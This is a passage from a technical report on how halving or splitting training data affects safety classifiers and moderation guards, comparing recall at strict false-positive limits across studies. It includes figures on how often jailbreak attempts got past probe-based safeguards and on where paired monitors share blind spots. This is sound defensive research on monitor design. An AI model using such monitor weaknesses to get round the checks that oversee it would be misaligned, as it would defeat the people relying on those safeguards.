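This formula fits the results of Tyagi and Heimersheim fairly well. They compared probes trained on all 1,750 non-spam messages with probes trained on equal numbers of spam and non-spam messages. With one to ten spam messages, cutting the non-spam to match lowered recall at 1% FPR by 9.3 points. By the formula, that cut should lower recall about as much as halving the spam examples, and the two measured effects were similar. With 50 to 150 spam messages, the matching cut lowered recall by only 1.5 points, presumably because the probes already had enough of both.

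A developer could therefore split only the harmless examples and train both classifiers on all the harmful ones. Each classifier would lose little performance according to this formula, but both would probably miss much of the same harmful content, because they would share the examples that most affect what they catch.

Lin and colleagues found that training examples should resemble the traffic, and this also holds at strict false-positive limits. Hu and colleagues trained another version of MULI on 1,667 toxic and 4,868 harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. It reached 33.4% recall on ToxicChat at 0.1% FPR. The version trained on 2,000 ToxicChat prompts did about as well with roughly a tenth as many toxic examples.

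### How harmless training data move the threshold

The formula treats all harmless examples alike, but a strict threshold depends on the unusual ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, shows the effect of leaving out a whole type of harmless text. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests, each in three wordings, and varied the harmless half of the training set. Each version's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Karne tested the versions on 105 other harmful requests that the protected chatbot would have answered.

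| Harmless training text | Harmless examples | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary prompts | 1,350 | 88.9% |
| Safe requests containing words associated with harm | 1,350 | 40.0% |
| Both | 2,700 | 90.2% |
| Both, with more of the second type | 5,850 | 87.6% |

When trained on the same number of examples as in the first row but with no ordinary prompts among them, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts a score close to 1. Karne had to raise the threshold to 0.9995 to reach a 1% FPR, and more than half of the harmful requests then scored below it. Adding more than 3,000 examples of a type the guard had already seen made no clear difference.

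Adding harmless training data can also reduce recall. When Karne trained the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording, recall was 42%. Adding 1,350 safe prompts that closely resemble harmful ones cut recall to 3.5%, because the guard learned to treat that style of writing as safe.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar dependence in Anthropic's classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples. A language model writes these examples to match a list of permitted and forbidden topics, in this case about chemical weapons. Including the synthetic examples of permitted topics improved robustness at a fixed false-positive limit by more than 40%, even though the classifiers also trained on a separate pool of harmless text. The permitted topics came in three groups: harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry. Leaving out any one group made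 the classifiers worse.

A random split of a large dataset keeps every common type of harmless text in both halves, so it should not cause a collapse like the one in Karne's second row, but a split by source or topic could. If one classifier were trained on all the ordinary chat and the other on all the difficult safe examples, the second might need so high a threshold that it would catch very little harmful text.

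The choice of harmless text for setting the threshold can matter as much as the training data. In Karne's tests, thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Resetting Qwen3Guard's threshold to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M instead raised its misses from 245 to 330 on a set of 344 harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam benchmark and 26% of those in a harder one. A developer who compares classifiers trained on full and halved data should therefore set both thresholds on the same harmless traffic, preferably a large sample.

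Some guards can't be set precisely to a strict false-positive limit. One of Karne's monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning and then gives nearly all flagged text a score close to 1. Its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. For a guard like that, random variation could easily hide the effect of halving the data.

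### Dataset size in Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, on subsets of their training data. They chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible within several false-positive limits. The strictest limit allowed refusals of multi-turn WildChat conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Recall at fixed limits improved substantially with more data. They show this trend in a graph but give no figures, so the result supports the direction of MULI's curve but doesn't establish how much recall is lost with less data.

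Cunningham and colleagues found no such gain for a linear probe on the activations of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their dataset, and more examples did not improve it. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so this is direct evidence that halving the data twice can leave performance unchanged at a strict limit. In roughly 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, about 1.4% of attempts succeeded against the best version of the probe, nearly as few as against a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.

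The two results may differ because a linear probe has much less to learn than a fine-tuned language model. The probe can only reweight features that Claude Sonnet 4 already computes, so its performance may level off with less data. The absolute size of the dataset also matters, and Cunningham and colleagues do not state it. If the full dataset had several million examples, a quarter of it would still be far larger than any of MULI's training sets.

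### Two layers under one false-positive limit

If two classifiers can each block a message and their false alarms are independent, a combined false-positive limit of 0.1% leaves each about 0.05%. In Jacob and colleagues' results, tightening the limit from 0.1% to 0.05% lowered recall far more than halving the data did. With all 20,000 examples, recall fell from 65.3% to 47.5%. A classifier trained on half the examples had 48.8% recall at the stricter limit.

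Two such detectors, each trained on 10,000 examples, would together catch 74% of attacks if their misses were independent. They would exceed the single detector's 65.3% recall only if the second missed less than about 68% of the attacks that the first missed. Training both on all the data would barely change that requirement.

In practice, combining two monitors doesn't always improve recall. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, with thresholds that kept each pair's combined FPR within 1%. When either monitor could flag a request, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 harmful requests, while the best single monitor missed 153. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Averaging the two scores, rather than letting either monitor flag alone, reduced one pair's misses to 133.

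Cunningham and colleagues had more success averaging the linear probe with a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, holding the pair to 0.1% refusals on WildChat. The combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone, and did better than a pair of fine-tuned language models. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the fine-tuned model's than the two fine-tuned models' scores were with each other. The probe and the language models were trained on the same distribution of data, so this difference came from how the classifiers worked, and the developers did not have to split their data to get it.

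A strict limit also doesn't have to apply to every layer. In Anthropic's later system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the fine-tuned classifier. The system refuses a message only after combining both scores, so the first layer can flag a hundred times as much traffic as the system refuses. At a comparably loose limit of 10% FPR, MULI caught 98% of toxic prompts with either 2,000 or 4,000 training examples.

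## Experiments that divide one dataset among several models

When a developer randomly splits a dataset of *n* examples in half and trains a classifier on each half, both classifiers fall on the ordinary learning curve at *n*/2. Each half is a random sample of the full dataset, and each classifier is trained only on its own half. The losses that Sreedhar and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured on subsets therefore apply directly, with the usual caution about near-duplicates that land in both halves.

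A developer might instead give one classifier the public data and the other the company's own traffic, or divide the examples by labeling team or written policy. Each classifier then has fewer examples and also a different kind of example. If E_source(n/2) is the error of a classifier trained on such a half, its total cost has two parts:

E_source(n/2) − E(n) = [E(n/2) − E(n)] + [E_source(n/2) − E(n/2)]

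The first bracket is the ordinary increase in error from halving the data. The second is the effect of the changed distribution, which learning curves from random subsets cannot predict. A developer can measure this effect by training a third classifier on a random half of the dataset. More data from the same source may not reduce this part of the error, because even a guard that has learned one policy perfectly will make mistakes on traffic judged by another.

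The second bracket can also be negative. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn that adding academic datasets can hurt OpenAI's moderation classifier once the company has enough properly labeled data of its own. A classifier trained on a half made up of OpenAI's own traffic might therefore do better than one trained on the full dataset.

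### Image classifiers trained on up to 250 parts

Two well-known methods divide a dataset among many models to protect privacy. Papernot and colleagues (2016) introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. PATE trains a "teacher" model on each part of the dataset, and the teachers vote on labels for training a final model. Each training example can influence only one teacher, and random noise added to the vote count hides that influence.

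Researchers divided each of two image datasets among 250 models, called teachers. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, each teacher got 240 images. The average teacher was 83.9% accurate, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on all the data. On SVHN, which has about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, each teacher got about 2,400 images. The average teacher was 83.2% accurate, compared with 92.8% for a network trained on all the data.

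Dividing a dataset by 250 is almost eight halvings, so each halving lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 points on MNIST and 1.2 on SVHN. The first halving probably lowers it by less. If the errors followed a power law with no floor, the exponent would be 0.54 for MNIST and 0.15 for SVHN, and the first halving would raise the error from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST and from 7.2% to 8.0% on SVHN. Two points can't establish the curve's shape, but they show that an average over many halvings is a poor estimate of the first one.

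The other method, SISA, reduces the computation needed to delete a person's data from a trained system. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) divide the data into disjoint "shards", train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. When someone asks for deletion, they retrain only the model whose shard contained that person's data.

Most of Bourtoule and colleagues' figures are for the models' combined vote, which was consistently more accurate than a single model trained on one shard. Each model must therefore have lost more accuracy than the vote did. On three simple tasks, including MNIST and SVHN, the vote lost more than 5 points of accuracy with over 20 shards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the average loss was 18.8 points from a baseline of 76.2%. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to the number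 of examples per class in each shard, which is consistent with the importance of the number of harmful examples in moderation data.

Pretraining seems to help. In one experiment, ten models started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and split the training data of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each model had about 50 training images per class, and their vote lost only about 4 points. The task also changed, so comparing this result with the ImageNet one doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

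They also tried unequal shards, sorting the data by how likely each person was to request deletion. The vote was 94.4% accurate, compared with 95.7% for equal shards. The likelihoods came from three invented countries, so the shards presumably differed in size but not in content. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a split by source would affect accuracy.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest for guard models, since most of them trained small image networks from scratch. *SAFE* (2023), a later study, started from pretrained networks and covered seven image datasets, and accuracy still fell as the number of shards grew. Its method did much better than SISA with many shards by letting models use information from other shards, which gives up some of the separation of a disjoint split.

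### Text classifiers trained on separate parts

In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) applied SISA to text. They took 60,000 examples from each of three standard datasets, kept a fifth for testing and divided the rest among five BERT models. They trained only adapters, which are small layers added to the pretrained model. The table shows their results alongside those of Papernot and colleagues.

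| Task | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 250 | 240 | 99.2% | 83.9% (average member) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 250 | about 2,400 | 92.8% | 83.2% (average member) |
| Positive or negative movie reviews | 5 | 9,600 | 93% | 92% (vote) |
| Duplicate questions | 5 | 9,600 | 82% | 80% (vote) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 9,600 | 75% | 70% (vote) |

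For the text tasks, splitting the data into five parts raised the error of the models' combined vote by 11% to 20%, or roughly 5% to 8% per halving. The individual classifiers' error probably rose more. Some of the increase may come from the training procedure, because each model learned from its part in successive slices so that the researchers could undo the training on later slices. When they reduced the data further, accuracy fell again, and they suspect the models overfitted to the small slices.

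*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) extends this arrangement to larger language models. Its system fine-tunes a small share of the parameters of a model such as BERT or Llama, separately for each shard. Two guards built on one base model would have much the same design.

The experiment closest to content moderation is in *FairSISA* (Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues, 2023). *FairSISA* trained classifiers to separate toxic posts from normal ones, using HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. It compared one model trained on all the data with votes among three, five and seven models, each trained on a separate shard, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For BERT and two small GPT-style models, accuracy generally fell as the number of shards grew.

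Undertraining is a less likely explanation here than in some of the subset experiments. Kadhe and colleagues made more passes when they split the data into more shards, so they trained a model with a seventh of the posts for at least seven passes. Each model therefore got at least as many training steps as in one pass through the full dataset, although the full-data model could be trained for up to three.

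They also compared the true-positive and false-positive rates for posts that mention religion with those for posts that don't, and did the same for race. With random shards, the differences between the groups varied widely and were sometimes larger than for the single model. They became much larger when the researchers gave one shard equal numbers of toxic and normal posts with and without religious terms, and divided the remaining posts at random among the other shards. All the posts came from the same dataset, so changing the shards' composition alone made the errors more uneven.

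Dividing the data may hurt performance most on rare classes. Koch and Soll (2023), cited by Kadhe and colleagues, concluded that SISA disadvantages minority classes, and in moderation data the minority class is usually the harmful one. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest copying selected examples into several shards when the shards are too small, but they leave open how to choose the examples. For two guards, the rarest categories of harm would be an obvious choice, though the guards would then share any errors those examples cause.

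### OpenAI's label check

OpenAI has trained separate models on two parts of its moderation data, but it did so to find wrong labels. Markov and colleagues periodically split the training set in two, train a model on each part and use it to score the other part. They flag each example whose existing label differs from the model's prediction, then audit a random sample of the flagged examples. If more than 30% of the sample is mislabeled, people relabel all the flagged examples. The Qwen Team corrects labels in a similar way.

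This shows that a company can routinely train two moderation models on separate halves of its data. Markov and colleagues don't report how the two models compare with one trained on all the data, so we can't tell how much accuracy the split loses. The check also doesn't need very accurate models, since relabeling can go ahead even if the existing label was right in almost 70% of the disagreements. That error rate might be unacceptable in a deployed guard.

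### When the two halves come from different sources

Hu and colleagues trained one version of MULI on ToxicChat and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, then tested both on each dataset to see how much the source of the training data matters.

| Training source | Toxic training prompts | AUPRC on LMSYS-Chat-1M | Recall at 0.1% FPR on LMSYS-Chat-1M | AUPRC on ToxicChat | Recall at 0.1% FPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
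| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,667 | 0.982 | 66.9% | 0.796 | 33.4% |
| ToxicChat | 384 | 0.959 | 31.3% | 0.913 | 42.5% |

On LMSYS-Chat-1M, the version trained on ToxicChat missed 69% of toxic prompts, about twice as many as the version trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M data. This 35.5-point gap in recall is far larger than the drop in MULI's recall on ToxicChat from any single halving of the training data.

Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since the LMSYS-Chat-1M training set has more than four times as many toxic prompts. On ToxicChat, cutting the training set from 4,000 prompts to 1,000 lowered recall at the same limit by 13.5 points. If the effect is similar on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the amount of data explains less than half of the gap. The ToxicChat results also suggest that the source of the data matters, because the version trained on far fewer toxic examples caught more toxic prompts there.

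Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guards each had an advantage on test data from the source they were trained on. The results seem to show the opposite when averaged, since average F1 was almost the same after training on WildGuardMix (0.841) or Aegis 2.0 (0.846). The last two columns below give the advantage in F1 points, for guards trained on the full datasets and for guards trained on 5,000 examples each.

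| Test set | F1, trained on all of WildGuardMix | F1, trained on all of Aegis 2.0 | Own-source advantage, full data | Own-source advantage, 5,000 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 0.882 | 0.834 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| WildGuardMix responses | 0.785 | 0.764 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.838 | 0.857 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 0.770 | 0.844 | 7.4 | −1.6 |

With the full datasets, a guard scored about 4 F1 points higher on average than the other guard on test sets from its own training source. These advantages mostly cancel in the overall average, and on the five test sets from other sources the two guards differed by at most 1.8 points. The effect is probably real, because a second pair of guards, trained to give one-sentence reasons, showed an average advantage of 3.9 points on their own sources.

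With 5,000 examples each, the advantage disappears. This may be because a guard with little training still relies mostly on what the base model had already learned about harm, and learns one set of annotators' particular judgments only from more examples. Training on all of Aegis 2.0 instead of 5,000 examples raised F1 on Aegis responses by about 10 points but lowered it on WildGuardMix prompts from 0.870 to 0.834. This pattern needs confirmation because only one model was trained at each dataset size. If it holds, the extra performance lost by splitting by source instead of at random would grow with the size of the dataset.

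MULI's results on a third dataset, OpenAI's moderation benchmark, are consistent with this. The version trained on ToxicChat had 24.9% recall at 0.1% FPR, and the version trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M had 25.9%. Two classifiers can therefore perform about equally well on unfamiliar data and still differ greatly on traffic that resembles one of their training sets.

The choice of metric explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, changing the training source lowered MULI's AUPRC by only 2.4 points but lowered its recall at 0.1% FPR by 35.5. Sreedhar and colleagues measured F1 from the guard's own verdicts, and the gap between their guards might be much wider at a strict FPR limit. AUPRC doesn't always understate the effect, since on ToxicChat, where toxic prompts are rarer, it fell by 11.7 points and recall fell by 9.1.

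The models also differ in how much they have to learn from the labels. MULI's token weights come entirely from the labeled examples, and they changed with the source. A high score for "Sorry" as the first word of the answer was among the strongest signs of a toxic prompt in the version trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, but its weight was probably close to zero in the version trained on ToxicChat. The two reasoning guards had much more in common. Both started from the same Llama model, and DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, wrote the reasoning for both training sets. Their instructions also list the categories of harm, so they don't have to infer every category from examples.

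The sources may be more alike in the second study. The harm categories of WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 overlap, although WildGuardMix has more adversarial prompts. ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both contain real people's prompts to chatbots, but different teams labeled them, and their toxic prompts differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. OpenAI's moderation service gave a score above 0.5 to 71.5% of the toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. A developer therefore can't judge how similar two sources are from the type of text alone.

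Developers can reduce the mismatch without sharing labels. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where prompts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples. They added a training penalty that discourages the model from representing text from the two sources differently. This improved performance on OpenAI's traffic even when the training set had no labeled examples from it. A developer who splits data by source could apply the same penalty by giving each guard the other half's text without its labels.

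## Reports from companies that run moderation systems

Companies that moderate content have more labels than most researchers, and the labels come from the same traffic their classifiers are used on. Several companies report that they can train a classifier on a small fraction of the data they used before. Most of them also changed the labelers, the way they selected examples, or the model, so their results are better evidence about which labels are useful than about how much worse a classifier performs when its data is halved.

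### TikTok's curve with millions of labels

The nearest thing to a halving experiment comes from TikTok. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, to recognize videos that break the platform's rules. The model works offline and labels training data for the smaller classifiers that check live uploads. For each rule, the researchers had 1 to 5 million human-labeled videos, about 10% of them violations.

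For the rule on sexually suggestive content, cutting the training set in steps from 100% to 20% lowered recall at 50% precision from 63.0% to 55.2%. This measure is the share of violations the model catches when half of its flags are wrong. The cut equals about 2.3 halvings, so recall fell by an average of 3.4 points per halving. If the share of violations missed follows a power law with no floor, the two results give an exponent of 0.12, and the first halving would lower recall by 3.2 points. If that share has a floor of 30%, the first halving would lower recall by 2.7 points.

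This is a surprisingly large loss for a classifier with at least a million labels. Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guard, trained on public data, did almost as well with 5,000 examples as with 86,759, though they measured F1. TikTok's rule is harder to learn from few examples because it has 17 parts, some of which depend on small details in a single frame. The labels are also unreliable, since human annotators reached an F1 of only 0.73 on this rule. Undertraining seems a less likely explanation, because even the smallest set had at least 200,000 videos.

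An earlier result from the same company appears to conflict with this one, but it compares two different models. In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a similar LLaVA model on about 100,000 labeled videos, along with general captioning and question-answering data. The LLaVA model's best F1 was 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional video classifier trained on 50 times as many human labels. LLaVA starts with a pretrained 7-billion-parameter language model, and a well-pretrained model can beat an older one with 2% of the labels and still improve a good deal when it gets the rest.

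### Google's change from crowd labels to expert labels

Google reported the largest reduction in training data. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) fine-tuned two small Gemini models, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, to recognize unsafe advertisements. They compared about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with fewer than 500 from experts, on an easier task and a harder one.

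To choose ads for the experts to label, Krause and Chang first had a language model label a large collection of ads from a written description of the violation. They then grouped similar ads, looked for places where groups with opposite labels overlapped, and sent the experts pairs of nearly identical ads that the model had labeled differently. They fine-tuned the model on some of the expert labels, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. They stopped after five or six rounds, when the scores no longer rose.

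Because even experts disagree about such ads, Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of precision and recall:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement with experts (κ) | Easier task | Harder task |
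|---|---:|---:|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8B model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8B model, 250 to 450 expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25B model, about 100,000 crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25B model, 250 to 450 expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved on both tasks with several hundred times fewer labels. The result for the harder task is less certain, because its test portion had only about 150 ads, which gives κ a standard error of roughly 0.08.

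Quality, selection, quantity and class balance all changed together, with violations rising from about 5% of the crowd data to about 40% of the expert data. A rough calculation shows how much of the improvement could come from removing random mistakes. If two classes are equally common and a share ρ of the labels is wrong at random, then κ between those labels and the correct ones is 1 − 2ρ. For a detector that compares the average harmful example with the average harmless one, these mistakes multiply the difference between the averages by κ, so *n* noisy labels are about as useful as κ²·*n* correct ones.

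By this formula, raising κ from 0.59 to 0.83 would make up for halving the data. But if the experts are right, 100,000 crowd labels would also be equivalent to about 35,000 correct ones on the easier task and 17,000 on the harder one. After adjusting for the shortage of violations in the crowd data, the equivalent is still several thousand correct labels, more than ten times the number of expert labels. Random mistakes and class imbalance therefore can't explain why the crowd labels did worse.

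Crowd workers probably applied a somewhat different rule from the experts, and the model would only have learned that rule more precisely from more labels of the same kind. The selection of borderline ads must also have helped, especially since the test ads came from the same process. Halving the crowd data might therefore have lowered scores very little. Halving the expert data could lower them more, but Krause and Chang report no such test. They found that scores had stopped rising, which suggests that the last round's examples added little, but one round was only a fifth or a sixth of the data.

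Another team at Google also found that label quality limited its classifier. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's work on detecting ads that become offensive next to a particular search query. The team trained its first classifier only on human labels, which were inconsistent and included few offensive pairs of ads and queries. Larger networks didn't help and often became more confident in wrong answers.

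They then fine-tuned a large Gemini model on several thousand selected human labels and used it to label training data for a small, fast classifier. In a live test, the new classifier reduced the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% at the same false-positive rate. A classifier like this has so many machine-made labels that halving them would probably do little harm. But two classifiers trained on separate halves would still learn the same large model's mistakes. To keep them from sharing those mistakes, a developer would have to split the few thousand human labels and train two large models, one on each half.

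### Meta's reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model received the relevant policy and a piece of content, then wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They used three tasks drawn from Meta's production data.

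Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples of correct output. In the reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used, the model writes several answers to the same item, and each answer *i* receives a reward R_i. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The reward depended on whether the verdict was correct, but also on the answer's format, its length and the quality of its reasoning, which another language model could judge.

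Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task and 200 for another) often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands, measured mainly by recall at 90% precision. The judge's ratings supplied information that the labels alone didn't, and adding them raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 in one comparison, so a developer who trains a guard only on labels can't assume that a few hundred examples will be enough.

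Liu and colleagues also found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as training increased. It was low with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and leveled off between 4.8 and 9.6 billion. Halving the amount of training would barely reduce performance at the top of this curve but would reduce it a lot in the middle. However, the token count rises whether the model sees new examples or repeats old ones, so the curve doesn't show how many labels a developer needs.

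Other choices affected recall far more than halving the data plausibly would. On one task, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision from 18% to 81%. On another, the same model's recall rose from 5% to 59% when it gave a first verdict, reviewed the evidence and then gave a final verdict. Before that change, nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, which left few useful thresholds.

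The same team then tested whether it needed even a few hundred examples. It had an untrained Qwen model judge each of 677 examples six times, then sorted them into "easy" (all six verdicts were right), "hard" (all six were wrong) and "disagreement" (the verdicts differed).

| Examples used for reinforcement learning | Number | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
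| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 61 disagreement examples were as useful as the whole set (the group sizes don't quite add up, but the differences are too small to affect this). This may be because the formula for A_i gives zero when every answer to an item gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that item. This will often happen with easy or hard examples, at least for the part of the reward that depends on the verdict. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns something from every label, so an ordinary guard might lose much more if its developer threw away 90% of the data.

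### OpenAI's search for rare examples

When harm is rare, a random sample of traffic contains very little of it. In an older experiment, Markov and colleagues measured how much selecting examples helps. They trained a classifier on 6,000 public examples, used it to score 500,000 samples of OpenAI's production traffic, and chose about 2,000 of those to label and add to the training set. They ran three rounds of this with random selection and three with active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples. Their version of active learning combined random samples, samples the classifier scored as probably harmful, and samples with scores near 0.5, where it was least certain.

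| Content | Share of random samples | Share of actively selected samples | Expected number in 2,000 random samples | Expected number in 2,000 selected samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | 40.5% | 69 | 809 |
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 | 198 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | fewer than 1 | 13 |

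AUPRC improved more with active learning than with random sampling in every category, and after three rounds the gains were significant in all of them. Markov and colleagues graph the scores for each round without listing them, but they report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories.

Half of an actively selected batch would contain about 405 harmful examples, nearly six times as many as a whole random batch. For most categories, a developer who switches from random to active selection could therefore split the new labels between two classifiers and still give each one more harmful examples than before. The rarest category would remain a problem because each classifier would get only six or seven examples per round.

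The same researchers found that extra training data can be useless or harmful. When they added two machine-written examples with unreliable labels for every real one, performance fell, so discarding the machine-written two thirds of that training set would have improved the classifier. In another experiment, AUPRC for self-harm on production traffic was 0.063 after training on about 90,000 public examples and 0.086 after they added 69,000 carefully constructed synthetic ones. It rose to 0.621 when they added 60,000 labeled examples from production. A random half of the final set would contain about 30,000 production examples, but a classifier trained on a half with none would probably miss most self-harm content or raise many false alarms.

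### What changed besides the number of labels

An experiment on halving the data would keep the model, training method, labelers and way of choosing examples the same. Of these comparisons, only the one by Chen and colleagues at TikTok appears to keep all four the same, but it reports figures for cutting the data to a fifth.

| Comparison | Larger training set | Smaller training set | What else changed |
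|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chen and colleagues, TikTok | 1–5 million | a fifth of that | nothing reported |
| Wang and colleagues, TikTok | about 50 times the smaller set | about 100,000 | the model |
| Krause and Chang, Google | about 100,000 | 250–450 | labelers, selection and class balance |
| Liu and colleagues, Meta, two training methods | tens of thousands | a few hundred | the training method |
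| Liu and colleagues, Meta, filtered examples | 677 | 61 | selection |

Because the training data are private, outsiders can't retrain the classifiers on random halves, check the labels or count near-duplicates. Even the published scores are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues report 63.0% recall at 50% precision for their full-data model on suggestive videos, but 33.2% on the same metric for the same kind of model in another comparison.

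Neither figure can come from their balanced test set of about 1,500 videos. Nearly half of those videos are violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have almost 50% precision and perfect recall. The researchers must have used at least one other test set with a lower base rate. They don't report that rate, and the performance lost by halving the training data at a fixed precision depends on it.

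Meta's results have a similar gap. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an F1 of 0.61 on the first task in one experiment and 0.87 in the filtering test. The uncertainty interval was about 20 points wide for the first score and 3 for the second, so the test sets probably differed a great deal in size and perhaps in difficulty.

### Selection when two classifiers need different data

Meta's filtering test suggests that a single classifier can do as well when trained on half of a dataset as on the whole. But two classifiers with disjoint training sets can't both use the same 61 examples. If one received all the disagreement examples and the other the easy ones, their F1 scores would be about 0.88 and 0.79.

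A random split would give each classifier about 30 disagreement examples on average, but it could easily be as uneven as 38 and 23. A developer can avoid this by dividing the examples evenly, but Liu and colleagues didn't test a set of 30, so the effect of using a set that size is unknown.

Selecting before labeling is more promising. Finding disagreement examples doesn't require labels, because they are the examples on which the model's own answers conflict. About 9% of the examples in Meta's data were disagreements, so a developer could screen roughly 1,350 unlabeled items, find about 122 and give each classifier 61. The two training sets together would then need fewer than a fifth as many expert labels as the original 677. This assumes that Meta's result holds for other tasks and that the developer also uses reinforcement learning. If the two layers have different base models, the developer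 could select the items on which each model's answers conflict, and the two selections might overlap little to begin with.

### Developers with only a few hundred expert labels

A developer who can't select from a large pool may be on the steep part of the learning curve. Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guard lost 3.4 points of F1 when its training set fell from 1,000 examples to 500, although undertraining caused much of the drop. Krause and Chang's scores leveled off with a few hundred labels, but at 0.56 and 0.38, far below the agreement between experts. A small model may have reached its limit there, and a larger one might have kept learning.

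How long a developer stays on the steep part of the learning curve depends on how quickly new labels arrive. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Many of these labels need several rounds of correction, each taking weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

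If a team already has trained reviewers, splitting 600 labels between two classifiers sets each one back by about a week of labeling, plus time for corrections. A team that is just starting could need months to replace the missing half, and both classifiers would be weaker until then.

Policy changes can also make old labels wrong. TikTok often revises its guidelines monthly and has to retrain its annotators each time. Lu and colleagues measured the effect at Xiaohongshu, using a policy revision that changed the labels of 20% of posts. A fine-tuned Qwen model's average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, apparently because it had learned the old labels. This 11-point drop is larger than the 6.3 points that their case-based system lost when they halved its library. A company with millions of old labels may therefore have only a few hundred that show how a new rule works, and dividing those would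 do more harm than dividing the old ones.

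## An estimate of the loss at current dataset sizes

The table estimates how many points of F1 or recall a pretrained yes-or-no classifier loses when a developer halves its training set at random. "Measured" means researchers trained classifiers at roughly the sizes involved. "Extrapolated" means the figure comes from a power law or from sizes much further apart. Each range includes differences between experiments, but not the sampling error within each one.

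| Training examples before halving | F1 | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.4–3.4 (measured) | 2–12 (measured) | 0–14 (measured) |
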